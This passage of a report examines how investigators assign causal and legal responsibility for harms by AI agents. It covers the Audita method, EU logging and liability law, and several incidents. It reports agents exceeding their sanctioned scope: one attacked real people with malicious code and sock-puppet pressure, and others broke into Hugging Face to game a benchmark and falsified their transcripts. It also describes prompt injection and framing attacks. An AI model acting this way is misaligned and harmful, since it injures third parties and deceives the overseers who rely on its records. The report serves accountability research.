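3. **Grade.** It applies the modified Halpern–Pearl definition to the remaining commands and to required actions that nobody took, such as a missing order to halt. If two commands were each enough to cause the harm, each gets a degree of responsibility of 1/2.
4. **Replay.** It reruns the incident without each supposed cause, and reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by a set margin.
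5. **Verdict.** For each party, it reports which duties applied, which of them the party breached, whether the party's conduct made a difference, and how much harm resulted.

The last step follows the structure of negligence law, which requires duty, breach, causation and harm. Audita finds a party culpable only if it breached a duty and contributed to the outcome. If an agent skipped a required review but a safety lock stopped its command, the finding is breach without causation. For a courier instructed to prefer the bridge, the finding could be causation without breach.

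Du and Chen first tested Audita on language models solving school mathematics problems. A planner assigned the work, three solvers answered, an aggregator combined the answers and a verifier checked the result. They planted errors in three sets of 480 cases and measured the total difference between each method's responsibility scores and the correct ones:

| Method | Responsibility error |
|---|---|
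| Language-model judge reading the whole log | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita, with the correct answers available | 0.170 |
| Audita, without the correct answers | 0.159 |

In 138 of the 145 incidents, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible, because the aggregator had a duty that, if fulfilled, would have prevented the bad result. A method that names only one culprit can't get these cases right. The comparison also favors Audita, because the correct scores reflect the duties, which some of the other methods ignore. Shapley values had a lower error than Audita on the smallest model tested (0.041 compared with 0.111).

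### CulpaBench and accidents without a culprit

For physical incidents, Du and Chen built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated accidents in a facility where robots work near people. They based most of the causal patterns on 42 public records of robot accidents. These are the average responsibility errors for five patterns:

| Method | Two sufficient commands | Second command locked out | Command halted in time | Missing halt order | Chain of delegation | Average |
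|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Judge reading the whole log | 0.500 | 0.017 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.303 |
| Audita without duties | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.367 |
| Changing one step at a time | 1.000 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.433 |
| Shapley values | 0.833 | 0.667 | 0.095 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.452 |

The first two patterns have identical transcripts and differ only in whether the second command had any physical effect. A judge that reads only the transcript has to give both the same answer, so it is wrong about at least one.

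Du and Chen wrote a separate program to compute the correct answers, but it uses the same definitions of cause and duty as Audita. Audita's perfect score therefore shows that it implements those definitions correctly. It doesn't show that the definitions assign fault well. Without duties, Audita did worse on average than the judge, so its advantage here depends on information about what each party was supposed to do.

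The most useful result for an investigator is that an LLM judge blamed someone in each of 300 accidents where an outside event caused the harm and no party was at fault. It did so in all three formats tested, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer. Audita blamed nobody. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which is well behind current models, so the rate may be lower today. But the problem hasn't disappeared, since GPT-6.1 Sol also found mistakes in most of the successful coding runs that Shen and colleagues gave it.

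Judges also had trouble with omissions. In 74 further incidents, a machine struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had ordered it to halt, though all the commands that were sent complied with the rules. The judges blamed an innocent party in 67% to 100% of runs unless the prompt listed the supervisor who had stayed silent as a candidate.

### Framing an innocent agent

Du and Chen show that a dishonest agent can make an innocent one a real cause of harm, for example by behaving badly only when the innocent agent sends a routine message. Without that message there would have been no harm, so replaying the run without it would correctly identify the innocent agent as a but-for cause. The assassin who waited to see which drink the bodyguard had protected did something similar.

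In 600 simulations of such attacks, the innocent agent's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found it culpable. A finding of breach must be based on the accused's own signed messages or failure to act, and no one else's conduct can turn these into a violation of duty. Audita can also compare the attacker's conduct with a declared standard and show that the attacker's deviation from it made the innocent agent's message matter.

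Du and Chen acknowledge that this protection follows directly from how Audita defines culpability. The same definition means that Audita finds no breach when a solver follows every rule but makes an honest mistake that causes harm. Du and Chen prove that when honest mistakes are possible, no test based only on the record can both clear everyone who followed the rules and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm.

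The protection also depends on how well the duties are written. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of conduct, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. An outsider can't manufacture a breach, but whoever writes the duties can create or remove one by changing them, so a company that gives its agents few duties will see few breaches.

### Audita's three assumptions

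Audita can confirm a cause exactly only if the operator can rerun the same models with fixed settings, one replay at a time. With a hosted model, it has to repeat the replay and report a confidence interval. On Who&When, whose runs nobody can replay, a reduced version of Audita named the right agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the judges.

**All influence recorded.** When Du and Chen moved 31% of the coordination outside the recorded channel, 0.157 of the responsibility could no longer be traced. Reassuringly, Audita didn't shift it to anyone else in 1,200 simulated incidents. But agents that share files or browse the same websites can influence each other in many ways outside a message log, so the untraced share could be larger in practice.

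Audita assumes that keys are never stolen. Its signatures protect well against tampering with the record. Forged entries didn't affect Audita's verdict, but they led to an innocent party being blamed in all 450 tests on an unsigned copy. A thief with someone's key could still forge commands that would count as the victim's own conduct. Du and Chen leave the protection of keys to existing methods.

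A hijacked agent doesn't violate this last assumption, since it signs the harmful command with its own key. If the refund agent worked under Audita and had a duty not to take orders from customer messages, the verdict would correctly report a breach by the agent, but it wouldn't determine whether the company should have let it make payments.

Audita also becomes slow when many commands could have contributed. An analysis took 0.92 seconds with 8 candidate commands and 62 seconds with 14. All the evidence so far comes from simulations and language-model pipelines, none of it from physical robots or commercial systems.

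### From the agent's steps to people and firms

To connect an agent's action to the people behind it, an investigator needs a record of who delegated what to whom. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) says such a record should let an auditor recover the actions and their context, check them against policy, trace who was responsible and verify that nobody altered the evidence.

They propose measures for each requirement, such as the share of actions with a complete chain from the user through the agent and its tools to the outside service. For policies, they measure the share for which an auditor can determine compliance from the record. If a rule requires a person to approve refunds and the log has no field for approvals, the auditor can't tell whether the agent complied, however many events the log contains.

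Their evidence is mostly indirect. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security problems, 269 of them critical, which suggests poor record-keeping but doesn't measure it. A tool that checks and signs each action before it happens added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, so the delay doesn't justify failing to keep good records. But the tool recorded only the immediate actor and the session, not the full chain of delegation, which investigators most need to assign responsibility to people.

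With a complete chain, the investigator can test the people's decisions in the same way as the agent's. For the refund agent, the tests might be these:

| Party | Decision | Changed run |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Released a model that obeys instructions in customer messages | Use a model that resists them |
| Company running the agent | Let it pay refunds without approval | Add an approval step |
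| Supervisor | Ignored an alert | Stop the agent at the alert |
| Customer | Planted the instruction | Remove it from the message |

If each change would have stopped the payment, all four decisions are but-for causes with a degree of responsibility of 1. The investigator can't rank them by causation, so she has to ask what each party knew, intended and had a duty to do.

*Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formula for dividing responsibility among such parties. A party's causal contribution is the probability of harm in the run minus the probability with that party's decisions removed. Its share is proportional to this contribution if a reasonably informed person in its role could have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Any remainder goes to institutions, such as standards bodies, that could have closed the gap but didn't.

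The foreseeability condition sensibly prevents a company from escaping responsibility by failing to investigate risks. But if all four parties could have foreseen the refund, the formula gives them equal shares, even though only the customer intended to deceive anyone. Like the but-for test, it also counts neither party when either one's mistake alone would have caused the harm. And because it sets the parties' shares only relative to each other, it doesn't determine how large a remainder the institutions should bear.

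Hu and colleagues tested a different part of the proposal, a monitor that predicts from an agent's steps so far whether the run will fail. The monitor did much better than chance on four benchmarks. Some of its warning signs, such as a web page showing that a product is out of stock, aren't decisions.

In the researchers' worked example, the monitor flags a badly chosen search query and a detour to an outside search engine. The researchers assign the first to the developer of the agent's search skill, for not specifying its limits, and the second to the platform operator, for not restricting navigation. They assign some responsibility to the agent's developer, for not testing the combination, and almost none to the user. These assignments are plausible, but they come from the researchers' judgment about who should have prevented each step. The monitor shows only that runs containing such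 steps often fail.

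## What laws and incident investigations require

An investigator can use only what someone recorded, and the company that builds or runs an agent usually decides what to record long before anything goes wrong. European law will restrict that choice, but its main logging requirement hasn't taken effect yet.

### A right to an explanation before a duty to keep logs

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires *high-risk* systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Annex III lists some of these systems, including those used for credit scoring, hiring and education. When a decision based on an Annex III system seriously affects someone, Article 86 gives them a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

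Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed Article 12 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. For AI built into regulated products, Article 12 applies from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Mahale points out that the regulation didn't postpone Article 86. People have therefore had a right to an explanation since August 2026, about sixteen months before anyone has to keep the logs that could support one.

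A company could still dispute this, and a court would have to settle the point. Steptoe, another law firm, lists Chapter III, Section 1, which contains the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, among the postponed parts. The company could therefore argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so the right doesn't apply to any system yet.

The right also doesn't cover the agent's individual decisions. Suppose a bank refuses a loan on an agent's advice. The bank could explain that the agent recommended refusal, a loan officer agreed, and the main reason was a missed payment. This might satisfy Article 86 even if the agent had retrieved the wrong customer's file. Finding that mistake would require a record of the agent's steps, but the duty to explain falls on the bank, not on the company that built the agent.

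Article 12 may not produce such a record even after it takes effect. The logs have to support identifying risks, monitoring the system after its release, and monitoring by the organization that uses it. Mahale argues that a company could log enough for all three purposes and still be unable to say which retrieval or tool call determined a decision. The article specifies minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. A European standard could specify them for other systems, but the Commission's request for one covers logging in 32 words that only refer back to Article 12. The standards bodies have a draft, but its contents aren't public.

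Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years but logs for only six months, so the logs may disappear much sooner. Providers also only have to keep the logs under their control, so if an agent uses several outside services, perhaps no company has a log of the whole trajectory.

Article 73(6), which Mahale says has applied since August 2026, is the closest the Act comes to requiring causal analysis. After reporting a serious incident, the provider must investigate it. Until it has informed the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction keeps it possible to restart the agent, but the article doesn't specify what records the investigation should use.

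### Proving cause in a liability claim

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and counts software, including AI, as a product. A manufacturer has to pay for damage caused by a defect even if it wasn't careless. Damage includes injury, harm to private property and loss of private data, but not purely financial loss, so a company couldn't use the directive to recover money its support agent refunded to a dishonest customer.

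The person claiming compensation normally has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. If the claim is plausible, Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. Article 10 then helps the claimant with several presumptions:

- **Defect:** The court presumes a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.
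- **Causation:** The court presumes a causal link if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect.
- **Complexity:** If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that what it presumes is likely.

The manufacturer can rebut any of these.

The presumption of causation lets a claimant rely on a general causal claim instead of proving a particular one. Suppose a fault makes courier robots cross roads without waiting, and one of them injures a pedestrian. Injuries of this kind are typical of the fault, so the claimant doesn't have to show that waiting would have prevented this one. The manufacturer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that the robot would have hit the pedestrian even if it had waited. That is a but-for claim about a single trip,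 and proving it requires replaying the trip with the same chance events.

A manufacturer that can't replay the trip may therefore lose a case it could have won. But the disclosure duty covers only evidence the manufacturer has, so one that never logged the robot's steps has nothing to hand over. A claimant generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the manufacturer's identity. A company that keeps its logs for only the six-month minimum in the AI Act will often have deleted them before the claimant sues, which is a problem for both sides.

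### Mahale's list of what to record

Mahale, whose estimators separate decisive steps from inert ones, worked backwards from those estimators to a specification of what a provider would have to record. It has twelve requirements:

| Requirement | What the provider records or does | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| R1. Order | A run identifier, step numbers, and which earlier output each step used | Cutting the run at a chosen step to restart it or change an action |
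| R2. Step type | Whether a step is a model call, tool call, retrieval, memory access or branch | Choosing a suitable change, since an investigator can redraw a model's choice but not a payment |
| R3. Content | All inputs and outputs, or hashes of them with the content kept elsewhere | Reading the transcript, restoring the history and detecting later edits |
| R4. Outcome | A fixed scoring rule that doesn't call a model | Comparing runs without adding a judge's noise |
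| R5. Random draws | A key for each draw that depends only on the run, step and repetition | Replaying later steps with the same noise, so that inert steps score exactly zero |
| R6. Probabilities | The distribution from which the model drew each choice | Keeping the model's choices as similar as possible across two runs, which makes mediated effects more precise |
| R7. Software and hardware | Model version, software, chip, and whether batch size can affect results | Distinguishing the effect of a changed decision from rounding differences |
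| R8. Tool safety | Whether each tool has no effects, or is repeatable, reversible or unsafe | Knowing which calls an investigator can rerun |
| R9. Outside state | What each tool read, and when | Holding the environment fixed in a counterfactual |
| R10. Retention | Logs kept as long as the technical documentation | Running any of these analyses years later |
| R11. Shared runs | A common identifier, and a list of which company holds which part | Following cause and effect from one company's system to another's |
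| R12. Signed effects | Whether each effect was positive or negative, and how often a ratio was undefined | Checking a claim about how much of an effect passed through later steps |

Mahale considers R5 the most important to adopt early, because it takes no extra effort at the design stage and nobody can add it afterwards. R6 needs the most storage. Without R6, an investigator can still estimate mediated effects, but with wider intervals.

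Mahale says that most monitoring tools already provide R1 to R4, and that causal attribution also needs R5 to R9. That requirement is too strict for some questions, since measuring value drops requires neither R5 nor R6. Both are needed to determine what would have happened in a particular run.

A provider that met all twelve requirements might still be unable to answer that question. R9 covers only what the agent's tools read, so the courier's log wouldn't show whether the tunnel was open.

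The specification also doesn't provide for recording the rules the agent was supposed to follow, so it supports findings of cause but not of fault. Audita, the auditing system built around written duties, records those rules. The specification doesn't require a replay certificate either, which measures how well a restored run matches the original. Mahale's cost estimates are untested because no provider has tried to comply.

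### Replaying the AISI incident with different information

On 28 July 2026, the security team at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organizations in 10 of the 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 accounted for nine of these, out of 43 attempts. In the most serious case, it tried to get malicious code into a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer.

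UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces a follow-up study of why this happened, and Järviniemi and colleagues describe its experiments. Mythos 5 had called the people it attacked "personas", so one explanation was that it mistook them for characters in the exercise.

To test this, the researchers restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code. The model continued from a written summary of its earlier work, as agents routinely do on long tasks. The researchers replaced misleading words such as "persona" and added as many as 16 details indicating that the maintainer was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet connection was real. They ran 25 continuations for each of nine amounts of added detail. Another AI system simulated the tools' responses. The researchers also asked the model direct questions from the same starting point.

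| Possible explanation | Test | Result for Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| It lacked evidence that the person was real | Add up to 16 pieces of information | It continued the attack in all 25 runs with 16 additions |
| It couldn't recognise the harm | Ask whether the attack would harm a real person | From about four additions, it said yes more often than no |
| Nobody had clearly forbidden the attack | Also add a section saying not to attack | It continued in 3 of 25 runs |

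If the attack had depended on a lack of evidence, the added information should have made it less frequent. The rate didn't change, so correcting the model's information at this point would almost certainly not have prevented the attack. A clear prohibition usually would have, since attacks dropped from 25 to 3 when one was added, the largest effect of any change to the summary. AISI finds the three remaining attacks concerning. The comparison doesn't show whether a prohibition would work as well without the other 16 additions.

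The model's answers to direct questions are harder to interpret because they may not match what it assumed while working on the task. The results also depended on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in their main comparison often attacked despite answering yes. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear mismatch between their answers and their actions.

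Järviniemi and colleagues suspect *motivated reasoning*, in which a model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. They identified 15 types of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more invalid arguments than any other model tested. For example, it treated the year 2026 on a clock as a sign of a simulation, though the year was 2026. These results fit the hypothesis, but counting invalid arguments can't show that they led to the attack. A stronger test would delete such arguments from the model's reasoning whenever they appeared, as Macar and colleagues did with statements about self-preservation.

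The replay didn't locate the decision that led to the attack. In the original evaluation, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%. From the restart point, it continued the attack every time, even with 16 additions. The two figures measure somewhat different conduct, and the replay used simulated tools, but the difference suggests that the risk had already risen sharply before the restart point. Restarts from a series of earlier steps, like those Shen and colleagues ran on coding agents, could show where the risk rose.

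The researchers also tested the choice of model as a cause. They gave eight models 100 simulated scenarios in which the assigned target was in scope but other people were not. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to someone out of scope in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.3% for the later Mythos 5.1. If the simulations are a good guide to real tasks, using a different model would have greatly reduced the risk.

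Suspicion that the exercise was an alignment test appeared in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs, but much more often in runs of newer Claude models. The newer models may be safer, or they may only be better at detecting tests. GPT-6 Astra's output described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of runs.

AISI's evidence consists of restarts with an edited history, substitutions of one model for another, and automated readings of the models' reasoning. This is enough to estimate what Mythos 5 tends to do from one point in the run. But the experiments lack a series of earlier restart points and the run's original random draws, so AISI can't use them to identify which step caused the outcome in that run.

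### Tracing the agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three outside researchers learned in six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 joined the attack.

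The investigators could establish who did what from these records. They searched for the action that wrote each of 100 randomly sampled messages, and estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. They could also trace influence between agents. One coordinating agent sent roughly 10% of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

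The investigators could attribute about 95% of the agents to one unreleased model, which OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes as an internal research prototype. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed, and their reasoning suggested that they wanted to learn how the benchmark scored them so they could cheat.

The investigators couldn't show which agent's decision made the attack happen. One agent found working credentials for Hugging Face and, the next day, discovered the method that started the main attack. Its actions may not have been decisive, because other agents were also looking for credentials and might have found them later. The same is true of the agent that set up the main message board, because a different board had been in use five hours earlier. Removing either agent might have changed only how the attack happened, not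 whether it happened.

Any one agent's decision to join was even less likely to be critical. Suppose 50 agents would have been enough for the attack to succeed. With 700 taking part, 650 others would have had to stay out before one agent's participation became critical, so its degree of responsibility would be 1/651. That small number would be a poor reason to excuse any of the agents or the company that ran them.

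Testing these possibilities would require rerunning the agents, but METR couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and restricted access. A model preserved this way can still be tested later, but only if investigators can get access to it. The order of events was also approximate because the transcripts didn't give a time for each action. METR reconstructed the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones.

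The same limitation affects METR's explanation that impossible tasks encouraged the agents to cheat. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets can't be exploited in the intended way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had such tasks. The explanation is convincing, but testing it directly would mean giving the same agents only solvable tasks and checking whether a similar attack developed.

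The transcripts weren't fully reliable. The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts and check how they had reached their answers, and many of them researched ways to falsify the transcripts as a result. OpenAI hadn't included such a check. At least 96 transcripts contained tool calls with falsified commands or results. METR found only small, obvious tests of falsification, but couldn't rule out subtler cases. This is a strong argument for storing logs where an agent can't alter them, since hashing or signing an entry doesn't help if the entry was false when the system recorded it.

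METR also had to rely on AI agents to read most of the material, and these analyst agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation. METR found that the analyst agents often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. When one described an attempt to submit malicious code under a harmless description, it did not make clear that the attempt was deceptive.

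METR's investigation relied on transcripts and message tracing, without reruns of the attack or other counterfactual evidence. Its agreed scope excluded how the behavior arose in training and whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate. METR therefore had little basis for assigning fault to people or to OpenAI, and didn't try to.

### Waymo's attentive human driver

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a parked SUV and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that the car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It also said that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph.

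Unlike METR's account, this is a counterfactual about a particular event, with a reference driver as the baseline. It keeps the situation the same and replaces the car's reaction with a human's. If the model is right, the difference in speed is important, because a car moving at 14 mph has more than five times the kinetic energy of one moving at 6 mph.

However, "the same situation" includes approaching at 17 mph. The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into whether the car had been cautious enough near a school at drop-off time. Answering that question requires a different baseline, a driver who had already slowed down because children might run out.

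A rough calculation shows how much the approach speed matters. Under constant braking, a car loses the same amount of speed squared over the same distance. Waymo's car lost

17² − 6² = 253,

so a car braking equally hard over that distance would have stopped before contact if it had been traveling at √253, or about 15.9 mph. If the child had appeared at the same distance ahead, approaching just over 1 mph slower could have prevented the collision.

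Waymo's comparison can therefore be correct about the braking even if the approach speed was a but-for cause of the injury. Whether driving at 17 mph was also a fault depends on what a careful driver should do outside a school, which a model of reaction times can't determine. Waymo's statement gave the 14 mph result but not the calculation behind it, an uncertainty range, or a comparison with a slower approach. An investigator with the car's sensor log could supply all three.
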